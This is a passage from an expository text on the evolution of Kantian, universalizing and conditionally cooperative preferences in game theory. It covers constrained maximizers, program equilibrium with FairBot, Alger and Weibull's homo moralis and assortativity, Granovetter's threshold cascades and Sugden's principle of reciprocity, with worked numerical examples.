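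Dividing by rq/3 and rearranging gives p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, the right-hand side is 3, so mutual recognition has to be more than three times as likely as being fooled.

For Curry and Roemer's game with a = −1 and b = 1.5, the same derivation gives the condition p/q > 1.5 + (1 − r)/r. This always holds when types are visible (p = 1, q = 0) and never holds when types are hidden and Kantians cooperate with everyone (p = q = 1).

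| Share of constrained maximizers | Required p/q, Gauthier's payoffs | Required p/q, Curry and Roemer's game |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 11 | 10.5 |
| 1% | 101 | 100.5 |

Recognition good enough to preserve a large group of cooperators may be far too poor for a small group to grow. With Gauthier's payoffs, if constrained maximizers are five times as likely to cooperate when they meet each other as to be exploited when they meet a straightforward maximizer, they spread if they make up more than a quarter of the population and die out if they make up less.

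They can change the ratio by being more or less suspicious. Suppose trusting agents have p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, a ratio of 3, and cautious agents, who demand stronger evidence, have p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, a ratio of 10. If constrained maximizers are a fifth of the population, they need a ratio above 6, so only the cautious ones do better than Nash players. If they are nine tenths, both kinds do better than Nash players, but the trusting ones earn more (about 0.59, against 0.48) because the cautious ones turn away many good partners. Universalizers should probably be more suspicious when they are rare.

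Nash players gain from getting better at deception, which raises q. Gauthier thought that constrained maximizers would have to develop and keep using their ability to judge others. His condition treats p and q as fixed, so it can't show which side would gain the advantage. A group that has long been free of impostors would seem to have little reason to keep practicing this skill.

### Laslier's objection

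Mimicry is not a threat in the stag hunt, so universalizers might do well there without recognizing anyone. But Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction?*, used an explicit model of evolution to show that Kantians don't always drive Nash players to extinction in games of pure coordination. Roemer had claimed in *How We Cooperate* that they do, using "pure coordination" to mean games with several Nash equilibria, some better for everyone than others.

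*Kantian evolutionary game theory* (Lacombe, 2023) describes the model using the stag hunt payoffs given above. Roemer had assumed that Kantians hunt stags and Nash players hunt hares. But a Nash player does whatever is best for itself, which is to hunt stags if enough others do. Laslier therefore lets two things change over time: the share of Kantians, who always hunt stags, and how often Nash players hunt stags. Both change in response to the payoffs, and Laslier expects Nash players to change what they hunt faster than people change type.

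If a share y of the whole population hunts stags, a stag hunter earns 2y − 1 on average and a hare hunter y/2, so stags are the better choice only if y is above two thirds. If 30% are Kantians and Nash players hunt stags half the time, y is 0.65. Kantians then earn 0.30 and Nash players about 0.31. Nash players shift toward hares, which makes stag hunting even less rewarding, and the Kantians die out. They would die out even if they universalized only over fellow Kantians. They would still choose stags, because they would earn 0.175 each if they all switched to hares.

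Now suppose 40% are Kantians, so y is 0.7. Kantians earn more than Nash players at first, but the Nash players also learn to hunt stags. Once they all do, the two types earn the same and selection stops. If Nash players adjust their hunting five times as fast as people change type, Lacombe's equations imply that the share of Kantians rises only from 40% to about 43%. Everyone ends up cooperating, but most are still Nash players.

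Even if Nash players always hunted hares, as Roemer assumes, Kantians in this game would still need to be more than two thirds of the population to earn more than Nash players. Kantians would do much better if types were visible. A Nash player who recognizes a Kantian does best by hunting the stag with her, so a Kantian would earn 1 in every match, however rare Kantians were.

In his response to the symposium on his book, Roemer wrote that his five commentators, including Laslier, had forced him to rethink a number of his claims. Laslier's counterexample limits the claim about extinction, but it does not affect the more modest claim that a large enough group of Kantians can lead Nash players to a better equilibrium.

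### Kantian shepherds over generations

In the models above, a type spreads if its members earn more. Bezin and Ponthière suppose instead that people acquire their way of reasoning from their parents and other adults around them. In their model of shepherds on common land, this is enough for Kantians to survive even though Nash shepherds keep more sheep and do better materially.

Each shepherd has one child and decides how much effort to put into passing on his own type. Effort is a burden, and it determines the probability that the child takes after the parent. Otherwise, the child copies a randomly chosen adult. Parents care about their children but judge how well they do by their own standard. A Kantian parent considers how well the child would do if everybody kept a flock as large as the child's, while a Nash parent considers how well the child will do given the flocks that others actually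 keep. Each parent therefore prefers a child of the same type.

When Kantians are rare, a child who copies a random adult will probably become a Nash player. Kantian parents therefore try hard to pass on their type, while Nash parents hardly need to try. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of adults are Kantians, and that Kantian parents succeed with probability 0.45 and Nash parents with probability 0.05. If a parent fails, the child copies a random adult. A Kantian's child then becomes a Kantian with probability 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.1, or about 0.51, and a Nash player's child with probability 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.10. The share of Kantians rises from 10% to 13.6% in the next generation. Nash players have the same advantage when they are rare, so neither type disappears.

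Nobody in this model has to recognize a stranger's type. The Kantians can survive because every shepherd has exactly one child, however well his flock does, and because children don't prefer to copy successful adults. If children did, the larger earnings of the Nash shepherds would put the Kantians at a disadvantage again. The model is a better fit for moral views that families hand down than for habits that people drop when they stop being profitable.

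Payoffs still matter indirectly, through what parents want for their children. When a weak quota on sheep makes Nash shepherds better off, Nash parents try harder to pass on their type, and Kantian parents try less hard. In some cases the share of Kantians falls so far that the land ends up more overgrazed than it would be without the quota. A tax on sheep had the opposite effect in the simulations.

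An earlier version of the paper, from 2016, considered Kantians who universalize only over other Kantians. Bezin and Ponthière found that they survive too. For any given mix of types, a population with these Kantians keeps more sheep in total than one whose Kantians universalize over everyone. But the kind of Kantian also affects how the mix changes over time, so either kind can lead to less overgrazing in the long run, depending on the circumstances.

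### Agents that read each other's code

Types are most visible when agents can read each other's decision procedures. Game theorists model this by having each player submit a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium*, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

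The simplest cooperative program compares its own code with the other program's, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it both cooperate, and a mimic has to copy the whole program, including the part that cooperates, to get the same treatment. But two such programs defect against each other if they have even a harmless difference, such as an extra space.

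In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues analyzed a more tolerant program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A false promise to cooperate doesn't change this, because FairBot cooperates only if it can prove what the other program will do.

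Two FairBots also cooperate, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The explanation relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. This works even if different people wrote the two programs in different ways.

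In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates its partner instead of looking for proofs. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. Two such programs always cooperate, after about 20 nested simulations on average, but a defector can exploit them 5% of the time. In Gauthier's terms, p is 1 and q is 0.05. In Curry and Roemer's game with a = −1 and b = 1.5, these programs would do better than defectors once they made up slightly more than 5% of the population.

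Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only its own program. Any feasible pair of payoffs can arise in some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the other could hold them to. Cooperative programs can also defect against each other. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against FairBot, so FairBot defects too.

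FairBot needs a partner whose behavior it can work out. A practical version has to limit its search, so it treats a sincere cooperator as a defector if the cooperator's code is too complicated to work out within that limit. Both players also have to know that the program they read is the one that will act. Otherwise a defector can show its partner a copy of FairBot and run something else. Unlike people, software can in principle offer this kind of access to its reasoning, but whether AI agents can actually recognize one another this way is an empirical question.

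## Partial Kantian preferences

Universalizers who can't recognize one another can still limit their losses to free-riders by universalizing only in part. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, study agents who care about the payoff they actually get and also about the payoff they would get if others acted as they do. If π(x, y) is an agent's payoff from doing x when its partner does y, *homo moralis* chooses x to maximize

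(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x).

The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's *degree of morality*. With κ = 0 the agent is a Nash player, and with κ = 1 it is a full universalizer that ignores what the partner does. In symmetric games, these are the preferences that Salonia later derived from his axioms.

The economist Theodore Bergstrom had described the halfway case (κ = ½) in 1995. He found that, between siblings, evolution favors the behavior two people would choose if they gave equal weight to their actual and their universalized payoffs. He called such people "semi-Kantian".

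### What a little morality costs

In the two-agent contribution game, an agent that gives x to a partner who gives y earns x + y − x²/2, and would earn 2x − x²/2 if the partner also gave x. Homo moralis therefore maximizes

(1 + κ)x + (1 − κ)y − x²/2.

This is highest at x = 1 + κ, whatever the partner gives. Alger and Weibull (2012) derive the same contribution in an earlier version of *Homo Moralis*. Against a Nash player, who gives 1, homo moralis earns 1.5 − κ²/2 and the Nash player earns 1.5 + κ.

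| κ | Gives | Earns with a Nash partner | Nash partner earns | Earns with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.495 | 1.6 | 1.595 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.469 | 1.75 | 1.719 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 2 | 1.875 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

Homo moralis with any positive κ earns less than 1.5 against a Nash player, so it is absolutely exploited, but the loss is small when κ is small. A Nash player contributes until one more unit would bring it no net gain, so contributing slightly more lowers its payoff very little. The loss grows with the square of κ, while the partner's gain grows in proportion to κ. An agent with κ = 0.1 gives its partner a tenth of the benefit that a full universalizer would, and loses a hundredth as much. When two agents with κ = ½ meet, they get three quarters of the gain that two full universalizers would get over Nash play.

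Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, extend the definition to groups of any size. In the general form, the agent gives a separate weight to each possible number of others who do as it does. In the simplest version, the agent imagines that each of the others independently copies its action with probability κ and otherwise acts as planned.

In the contribution game with ten agents, homo moralis with degree of morality κ gives 1 + 9κ. If the other nine are Nash players, it loses (9κ)²/2 compared with all-Nash play. With κ = 0.1, it gives 1.9 and loses about 0.4 of the 9.5 it would have earned, while each of the other nine gains 0.9. With κ = ½, it gives 5.5 and loses 10.1, which is more than it would have earned if everyone had been a Nash player. A degree of morality that causes only a small loss in a pair can therefore cause a very large loss in a bigger group.

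### Whom homo moralis cooperates with

In the prisoner's dilemma, homo moralis may treat cooperators and defectors differently. Suppose that it must either cooperate or defect, without randomizing.

If its partner cooperates, cooperating is worth R, both actually and when universalized. Defecting actually yields T but would yield P if both did it, so it is worth (1 − κ)T + κP. Homo moralis therefore cooperates with a cooperator if

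κ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If its partner defects, cooperating is worth (1 − κ)S + κR and defecting is worth P. Homo moralis therefore cooperates with a defector if

κ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, the thresholds are 1/3 for a cooperating partner and 1/2 for a defecting one. An agent with κ between these values is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the thresholds are 1/2 for a cooperating partner and 1/3 for a defecting one, so an agent with κ between these values cooperates only with defectors.

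The two games differ in whether a player gives up more by cooperating with a cooperator, which means giving up T − R, or with a defector, which means giving up P − S. Each threshold equals the amount given up divided by the sum of that amount and R − P, so homo moralis needs a higher degree of morality to cooperate where it gives up more. If T − R is less than P − S, degrees of morality between the two thresholds produce conditional cooperation, in which homo moralis cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. If T − R is greater, degrees between the thresholds lead it to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors.

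The two fishers on the lake are in the second situation, with payoffs of 20, 18, 16 and 15 and the same thresholds of 1/2 and 1/3. A fisher with κ = 0.4 goes home after 3 hours if her neighbor fishes for 4, but stays for 4 if her neighbor goes home after 3. She gives way to a free-rider and takes advantage of a universalizer, so partial morality is not always a form of conditional cooperation.

Istrate objects that homo moralis acts like a Nash player in the prisoner's dilemma and in constant-sum games unless κ = 1. This is true of constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two players who act alike split a fixed total, so the universalized payoff is the same for every action and can't influence the choice. But the claim about the prisoner's dilemma does not follow from the definition of homo moralis. With Istrate's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold for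 cooperating is κ = 1/2 whether the other player cooperates or defects, so any agent with a higher κ always cooperates.

Alger and Weibull's own example, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, contradicts the claim as well. Their players may randomize. Two players with the same κ always defect if κ is at most 1/4, cooperate with increasing probability as κ rises, and always cooperate once κ reaches 2/3. (These payoffs are the 5, 3, 1 and 0 from above with 2 added to each. The bounds differ from 1/3 and 1/2 because a player who universalizes a *probability* of cooperating also counts the cases in which only one of the two ends up cooperating.)

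### Why the stable degree of morality equals assortativity

Even if a Nash player always does better than its moral partner, whether evolution eliminates morality depends on *assortativity* (σ), which measures how much more likely an agent is to meet its own type than it would be under random matching. When a type is very rare, σ is the probability that one of its members meets another.

Suppose that nearly everyone in the contribution game gives x, and that a few newcomers appear who give y. Nobody can tell the types apart. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and otherwise meets a resident, so its average payoff is

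(1 + σ)y + (1 − σ)x − y²/2.

Homo moralis maximizes the same formula, with κ in place of σ. The most successful newcomer therefore gives 1 + σ. If the residents already give 1 + σ, newcomers who give any other amount earn less than the residents. If the residents give anything else, newcomers who give 1 + σ earn more and spread. So κ = σ is the only stable degree of morality.

The residents earn 2x − x²/2, so a newcomer's advantage over them is

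(y − x)(1 + σ − (x + y)/2).

This advantage stays the same however common each type is, provided assortativity doesn't change as the newcomers multiply. It also implies that homo moralis with a positive κ earns more on average than a Nash player if κ is less than 2σ.

For example, let σ be 0.25, and suppose that half the population is homo moralis with κ = 0.25 and the other half are Nash players. When the two types meet, the Nash player earns 1.75 and homo moralis about 1.47. But homo moralis meets its own kind in 62.5% of its matches and earns 1.72 in those. It averages 1.625, compared with 1.594 for Nash players, so it spreads even though it earns less in every mixed pair. Full universalizers would die out in the same population, because they earn at least as much on average as Nash players only if σ is at least one half.

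With σ = 0.25, members of a population of the stable type earn 1.72 each, less than the 2 each that full universalizers would earn. But newcomers who give less could invade a population of full universalizers. Alger and Weibull write that the stable type "preempts mutants," meaning that the residents already do what would be best for a newcomer, so no newcomer can do better.

### The general theorem

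Alger and Weibull prove a general version for symmetric games between two players. Homo moralis with κ = σ is evolutionarily stable against all types that act differently from it, which may include altruists, people who dislike inequality, or agents committed to a single action. Conversely, any type with one settled way of acting that differs from the behavior of homo moralis with κ = σ is unstable, provided that agents committed to any given action can appear. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

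- Homo moralis with κ = σ has only one best reply to each action that it could settle on.
- Agents can't influence whom they meet, and σ does not change through evolution.
- Agents know which types exist and how common they are, and each does what is best by its own preferences.
- No agent knows its partner's type.

The last assumption matters most. If types are private, nobody can treat a moral partner differently, so an agent can't profit from mimicry or from a reputation for being generous or tough.

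Alger and Weibull (2016) prove a similar result for groups of any finite size. In the contribution game, the stable contribution in a group of ten is 1 + 9σ.

Inheritance can produce assortativity without anyone recognizing who shares their values. Suppose each child copies the values of one parent, chosen at random, and that a new set of values is very rare. A child with these values almost certainly has only one parent who holds them. Its sibling had an even chance of copying that parent, so σ is one half. This is why Bergstrom's siblings are semi-Kantian. His siblings inherit their behavior rather than their preferences, but Alger and Weibull show that both kinds of evolution lead to the same behavior when homo moralis with κ = σ has a unique best reply.

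Alger and Weibull's other example concerns business partners. A teacher introduces new ideas about business ethics to a graduating class of 100, and on average 40 students adopt them. Half of all graduates go into business with a classmate and the rest with somebody from another school. The probability that a graduate with the new ethics ends up with a partner who shares them is then ½ × 39/99, or about 0.2, even if nobody asks about ethics when choosing a partner.

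If graduates can see which school a partner attended, but not what the partner believes, evolution favors a separate degree of morality for each kind of partner. That degree is 0 toward people from other schools and 39/99, or about 0.39, toward classmates. Likewise, the same person may be quite moral within the family and selfish in a large anonymous market. Such people would therefore have little to fear from free-riders outside their group, with whom they act as Nash players, but free-riders inside it could still exploit them.

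### Randomizing, and the rival claim of altruism

*Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample to the theorem as Alger and Weibull state it. In the game it uses, σ is ½, and the residents, with κ = ½, all choose 1.5 and earn 3.75. A newcomer that chooses 1.45 or 1.55 with equal probability earns about 3.7512, so it can invade. Akdeniz and colleagues regard this failure as minor and repairable by excluding newcomers with certain oddly shaped preferences.

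They consider it more serious that the theorem can fail once residents randomize too. Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where κ and σ are both 0.4. If homo moralis universalizes single actions, it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner cooperates a third of the time, so a whole population can settle on that rate and earn 1.89 each. But a newcomer type that cooperates half the time would earn 1.90 and spread.

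The residents go wrong because each imagines that the partner copies whichever action it picks. But two newcomers of the same type share only a probability, and each randomizes separately. The rate that no newcomer can beat is 3/7. Homo moralis chooses this rate if it universalizes the probability rather than the action, as Alger and Weibull assume for the prisoner's dilemma.

Altruists who value their partner's payoff at 0.4 times their own also choose it. Akdeniz and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium among agents who universalize probabilities is also an equilibrium among altruists who give weight σ to their partner's payoff. In the contribution game, an altruist with weight α gives 1 + α, just as homo moralis gives 1 + κ. Evolution under assortative matching may therefore produce altruism as easily as partial universalizing, and in many games an observer could not tell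 which it had produced.

In other games the two motives lead to different actions. Alger and Weibull describe an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them. Two people earn something only if they act differently. The one who takes the first action then gets 2, and the one who takes the second gets 1. In one country everyone takes the first action, so everyone earns nothing. A visiting altruist or Nash player would take the second action, earning 1 while the native partner earns 2. A visiting full universalizer would choose at random, because that is what she would want both people to do. She and her partner would then earn only half as much on average, even though nobody is exploiting her.

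### Several degrees of morality in one population

Real populations may contain several degrees of morality at once. In the contribution game, such a mixture can't last unless types tie exactly, because the same type has the advantage whatever the proportions. In other games, a type may do well only while it is rare.

If agents in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and σ = 0.4, must either cooperate or defect outright, those with κ above ½ always cooperate and those with κ below ⅓ always defect. When a share p of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.2 + 1.8p on average and defectors earn 1 + 2.4p. Cooperators earn more than defectors when p is below a third and less when it is above, so the population settles where a third are moral and two thirds are selfish, and both types earn 1.8. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator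 gets nothing, but cooperators make up for this by meeting each other more often than they would by chance.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −1, the same types can't coexist. Cooperators earn 0.6 + 2.4p and defectors earn 1 + 1.8p, so cooperators do better only when they make up more than two thirds of the population. They take over if they start above that share and disappear if they start below it, so whether a population ends up moral or selfish depends on its history.

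The coexistence in the first game is also fragile, because it lasts only as long as nobody randomizes. The two resident types both earn 1.8 on average, but a new type that cooperates half the time would earn 1.9.

### When agents know each other's degree of morality

Akdeniz and colleagues doubt that hidden types and assortativity explain human morality, and consider the evidence from other species mixed at best. In their view, humans are not unusually likely to live among relatives, and their moral behavior extends to people with whom they share no recent ancestry. Humans are also better than other animals at working out what others want, which the theorem assumes they can't do.

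In *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, Alger and Lehmann (2023) vary this assumption. Their population consists of very many groups of two. Some offspring stay where they were born and others move away, so neighbors are sometimes related. When types are private, κ tends to evolve toward the degree of relatedness between neighbors, which plays the role of σ. Alger and Lehmann also study whether small mutations would lead a population to the stable value. In the contribution game, such mutations would, because whenever people give less than 1 + σ, mutants who give slightly more do better.

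When agents know each other's type but have the same κ toward everyone, the stable value of κ depends on the game and on how people move between groups. An invented example shows how known types can support morality even without assortativity. Each of two agents gets the sum of their contributions plus three eighths of the product, minus x²/2, where x is its own contribution. Each contribution makes the other more valuable, so even a Nash player contributes more when its partner does.

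Two Nash players each give 1.6 and earn 2.88. In a population where everyone has κ = ⅓, each agent gives about 2.67 and earns 4.44. If a Nash player arrives and nobody recognizes it, it gives 2 and earns 4.67, so selfishness spreads. If its partners recognize it, they expect less from it and cut their contributions to about 2.41. The newcomer then gives about 1.90 and earns 4.23, less than the residents earn from each other.

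In this example, a resident gives a third of a unit more for every extra unit it expects from its partner, and the stable κ equals this response of one third. In games where a partner responds to generosity by doing less, as Nash players do on the lake, a reputation for morality hurts the agent who has it. Without assortativity, no positive κ would be stable in such games. In the contribution game, partners don't respond to each other's generosity, so knowing their type makes no difference to an agent whose κ is fixed.

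In Alger and Lehmann's last case, κ can depend on the partner. Agents then universalize fully with their own type. With other types, they use the κ that would be stable if types were known and matching were random. In the contribution game that κ is zero, so they behave much like Curry and Roemer's Kantians when types are visible, and depend just as much on recognizing one another.

### When matching itself evolves

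Alger and Weibull take σ as given. But people's tendency to seek out their own kind may depend on their genes or upbringing, just as their morality does. Newton (2017), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, lets evolution act on both, and the result that κ = σ no longer holds. Newton finds that behavior is unstable if it is Pareto-inefficient or not a Nash equilibrium.

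The contribution game suggests why. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the residents have κ = 0.25, so each gives 1.25 and earns about 1.72. A Nash player with the same σ averages only 1.69, but one that pairs at random meets almost only residents while its type is rare, and earns 1.75. Selfish newcomers therefore gain by avoiding one another, and they can undermine the residents as long as the residents accept strangers as partners.

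The residents are also vulnerable to newcomers who are *more* moral. Full universalizers who pair only with each other earn 2, so they can spread if they find one another while they are rare. If they later accept strangers, they become an even better target for Nash players, who would earn 2.5 from each of them.

Only an efficient Nash equilibrium can avoid both problems. The stag hunt has one, in which both hunters go after the stag. The contribution game and the prisoner's dilemma have none, since their Nash equilibrium is inefficient. So κ = σ describes the long run only if people's matching habits change much more slowly than their values, or if something outside their control determines whom they are matched with, as birth does for siblings.

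### Populations without assortativity

If agents meet at random and don't know each other's type, σ is zero, and the theorem implies that the stable κ is also zero. In the contribution game, an agent whose degree of morality is κ earns (κ² − κ′²)/2 less than an agent with a lower degree κ′, whatever the mix of types. Newcomers who are slightly less moral than the residents therefore always spread, and κ falls step by step until only Nash players remain. This decline doesn't require deliberate free-riders, only some agents who universalize a little less than others.

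Moral types decline more slowly when their morality is weaker. Suppose a population consists of Nash players and one moral type, and each agent leaves offspring in proportion to its payoff. The ratio of full universalizers to Nash players would halve in about two or three generations, but for agents with κ = 0.1, halving would take more than 200. A weak habit of universalizing could thus last a long time among strangers, and even a small amount of assortativity would preserve it. With σ = 0.06, for example, agents with κ = 0.1 would earn slightly more than Nash players.

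Selection also acts on morality only where morality changes what people do. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, agents with κ up to 1/4 defect as Nash players do, so selection doesn't drive them out.

Full cooperation can require high assortativity. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, take Alger and Weibull's result to imply that evolution selects cooperation in symmetric social dilemmas if matching is "sufficiently assortative". In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, where players may randomize, full cooperation would require σ to be at least 2/3. Siblings, with σ = ½, would cooperate two thirds of the time.

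## Cooperation conditional on what others do

An agent may be able to see what its partners do even if it can't tell what type they are. Roemer suggests that many people use this information to decide whether to universalize. He calls an agent a *conditional Kantian* if it takes the action it would want everyone to take, but only once at least a fraction q of the others do so. Someone with q = 30% starts to recycle when she sees or reads that 30% of her community recycles. An agent with q = 0 universalizes regardless of what the others do, and a Nash player never does.

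The social theorist Jon Elster calls people with thresholds between these extremes *quasi-moral* and reserves "Kantian" for those with q = 0. In *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms* (2005), he distinguishes quasi-moral norms from social and moral norms by what triggers them. Social norms rely on shame, so they work when others can see the agent, whereas quasi-moral norms work when the agent can see the others. Moral norms often depend on neither. If a city asks households to save water, for example, nobody knows how much the neighbors use, so a quasi-moral household has nothing to respond to. Bogotá's mayor Antanas Mockus changed this by having the city's total consumption announced on television.

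No one can tell from that total who is saving water or why. Conditional Kantians therefore need much less information than universalizers who have to recognize other universalizers, but conditional Kantians' cooperation can be fragile.

### How one Nash player can stop a cascade

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that the outcome can depend strongly on the exact mix of thresholds. Suppose ten agents each cooperate once a certain share of the others do, with thresholds of 0, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The agent with threshold 0 cooperates unprompted. The agent with threshold 10% then sees one of the nine others, or 11%, cooperating, so it joins. Those two are 22% of the others for the agent with threshold 20%, so it joins too, and so on until all ten cooperate.

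If the agent with threshold 50% becomes a Nash player, the five agents with lower thresholds still cooperate. But the agent with threshold 60% sees only five of the nine others cooperating, or 56%, so it does not cooperate. Neither do the three agents with higher thresholds, which leaves five cooperators in total.

The group reaches the same outcome if all ten agents start out cooperating. Once the Nash player quits, the agent with a 90% threshold sees eight of the nine others cooperating, or 89%, and quits as well. The agents with thresholds of 80%, 70% and 60% then quit in turn, so a single free-rider leaves the group with five fewer cooperators, counting the free-rider.

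The damage depends on which agent changes. If the agent with the 90% threshold changes, the other nine keep cooperating, but if the agent with the 10% threshold changes, only one cooperator remains. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 people, so everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 instead needs to see two rioters, one person breaks a window and nobody joins in. The crowds differ only in one person's threshold, but newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

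In a large population, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r cooperates today, a share F(r) will cooperate tomorrow. Cooperation grows while F(r) is above r, shrinks while it is below, and settles where the two are equal. Roemer sketches a case in which cooperation settles at an intermediate share, while the equilibria where nobody or everybody cooperates are unstable.

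In the group of ten, F(r) is only just high enough at each step, so any gap stops the process. If the thresholds were 0, 0, 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%, the group would have one more unconditional cooperator, and if any one agent became a Nash player, the other nine would still cooperate. Two Nash players could still stop the process in some cases.

The average threshold is a poor predictor of how many people end up cooperating. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve around 25%. With a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, cooperation settles at about 4% of the population, but with 13 points practically everyone cooperates, because the wider spread includes a few more people who are willing to start.

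### What the first cooperators risk

A threshold doesn't necessarily protect an agent from absolute exploitation. In the contribution game with ten agents, cooperators give 10 each and the others give 1. The cooperators do better than under all-Nash play only if there are at least six of them. The five who remain when the cascade stops halfway earn 5 each, compared with 9.5 under all-Nash play.

Agents who join early also bear losses while they wait for the others. Suppose the cascade adds one cooperator per round. The agent with threshold 0 earns −31 in the first round, −22 in the second, and 50 in the tenth. Its total over the ten rounds is 95, the same as it would have earned from ten rounds of all-Nash play. From then on it earns 40.5 more per round than it would under all-Nash play. If the cascade stops at five cooperators, the agent never makes up its early losses.

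An agent can avoid absolute exploitation by cooperating only after at least five of the nine others have. But if all ten agents do this, nobody starts. Everyone giving 10 and everyone giving 1 are then both equilibria. All the agents would prefer that everyone give 10, but somebody has to accept a risk to get there.

### Sugden's principle of reciprocity

The economist Robert Sugden had worked on the same problem with contributions of any size. In *Reciprocity* (Sugden, 1984), he uses *unconditional commitment* for the rule that one should give what one would want everyone to give, whatever the others do. He doubts that ordinary people would accept such a rule, because it requires them to help a group whose other members refuse to help them.

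Sugden's alternative is a *principle of reciprocity*. If everyone else in a group gives at least a certain amount, you must give at least that amount too, provided it is no more than you would most like every member of the group to give. Any collection of people can count as a group, including "everyone who contributes", so a free-rider doesn't release you from what you owe to the contributors. Beyond these obligations, people in his model look after their own interests.

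If all ten agents in the contribution game follow this principle, any common contribution from 1 to 10 is an equilibrium. Below 1, each agent would give more out of self-interest, and above 10, each would be giving more than it wants everyone to give. Payoffs range from 9.5 to 50, and in every equilibrium except the best one, everyone would give more if they knew the others would too. Sugden calls this an assurance problem. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma between Nash players, who would not give more even if they knew the others would.

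A leader can help the group only within limits. Suppose all ten give 1, then one raises its contribution to 2. Each of the others now forms a group of two with the leader. Taking everyone else's contributions as given, each would most like both members of its pair to give 2, so each must match the leader. The leader loses half a unit until the others respond, then earns 18 instead of 9.5.

But one leader can't bring the group to 3, because nobody would want a pair to give more than 2 each. Two leaders can, since each of the others would like a group of three to give 3 each. In general, m leaders can get the rest to give m + 1, and each leader again loses only half a unit until the rest follow. The group can reach 10 this way, but more agents have to move together at each step.

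Reciprocity is less fragile than fixed thresholds. If one of the ten is a Nash player, the highest equilibrium contribution for the other nine falls from 10 to 9. With six reciprocators, the highest contribution is 6, the same as six exclusive Kantians would give. Reciprocators never suffer absolute exploitation in these equilibria, but they may keep contributing only 1, whereas exclusive Kantians would not.

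Sugden considers this an advantage of his theory in explaining real behavior. Voluntary contributions pay for Britain's lifeboats but fail to provide many other public goods. People who followed unconditional commitment would contribute to every public good that benefits them.

Differences between people cause a further loss. Sugden proves that reciprocators can reach an efficient outcome only if they would all choose the same common contribution. In an invented example with the usual costs, one agent values each unit of the total contribution at 1 and a second values it at 2. The first would like both to give 2, and the second would like both to give 4. In the only equilibrium, both give 2, and they earn 2 and 6 respectively. Both would do better if the first gave 2.1 and the second gave 2.3, but the second has no duty to give more than the first.

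### Why cooperation declines in experiments

In laboratory public-goods games, people decide how much of their money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Elster reviews experiments by the economist Ernst Fehr and his collaborators, in which participants stay anonymous and don't expect to meet the same partners again. Self-interested participants would give nothing. Real participants give moderate amounts at first and less in later rounds, though contributions don't fall to zero. If participants can punish one another, contributions rise over the rounds, even when punishing costs the punisher money.

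Elster attributes the decline to conditional cooperation. When participants see their group's average contribution from the last round, anything short of full cooperation leads some of them to stop cooperating, which lowers the average and leads others to stop. He had earlier argued that a few unconditional cooperators would instead draw in people with low thresholds, and then people with higher ones. His example is the growing crowds in Leipzig before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Either process can happen, depending on people's thresholds and initial expectations.

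In experiments published in 2010, Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter found evidence of a more specific cause of the decline in contributions. They measured how much each participant wanted to give in response to others' contributions, and asked how much participants expected others to give. Most people wanted to give somewhat less than others did, and this preference explained the decline better than changes in their expectations did.

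Cooperation can decline even when nobody sets out to free-ride, if people give slightly less than others did. If everyone gives 90% of what the others gave on average in the previous round, contributions that start at 10 fall to about 3.9 by the tenth round, whereas Sugden's reciprocators would have stayed at 10.

### Where thresholds come from

Roemer and Granovetter take people's thresholds as given, while Alger (2025), in *Norms and norm change*, derives them from preferences. Her agents care about their own payoff and put weight γ on the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. They may also dislike making a larger sacrifice than others (with weight α) or a smaller one (with weight β).

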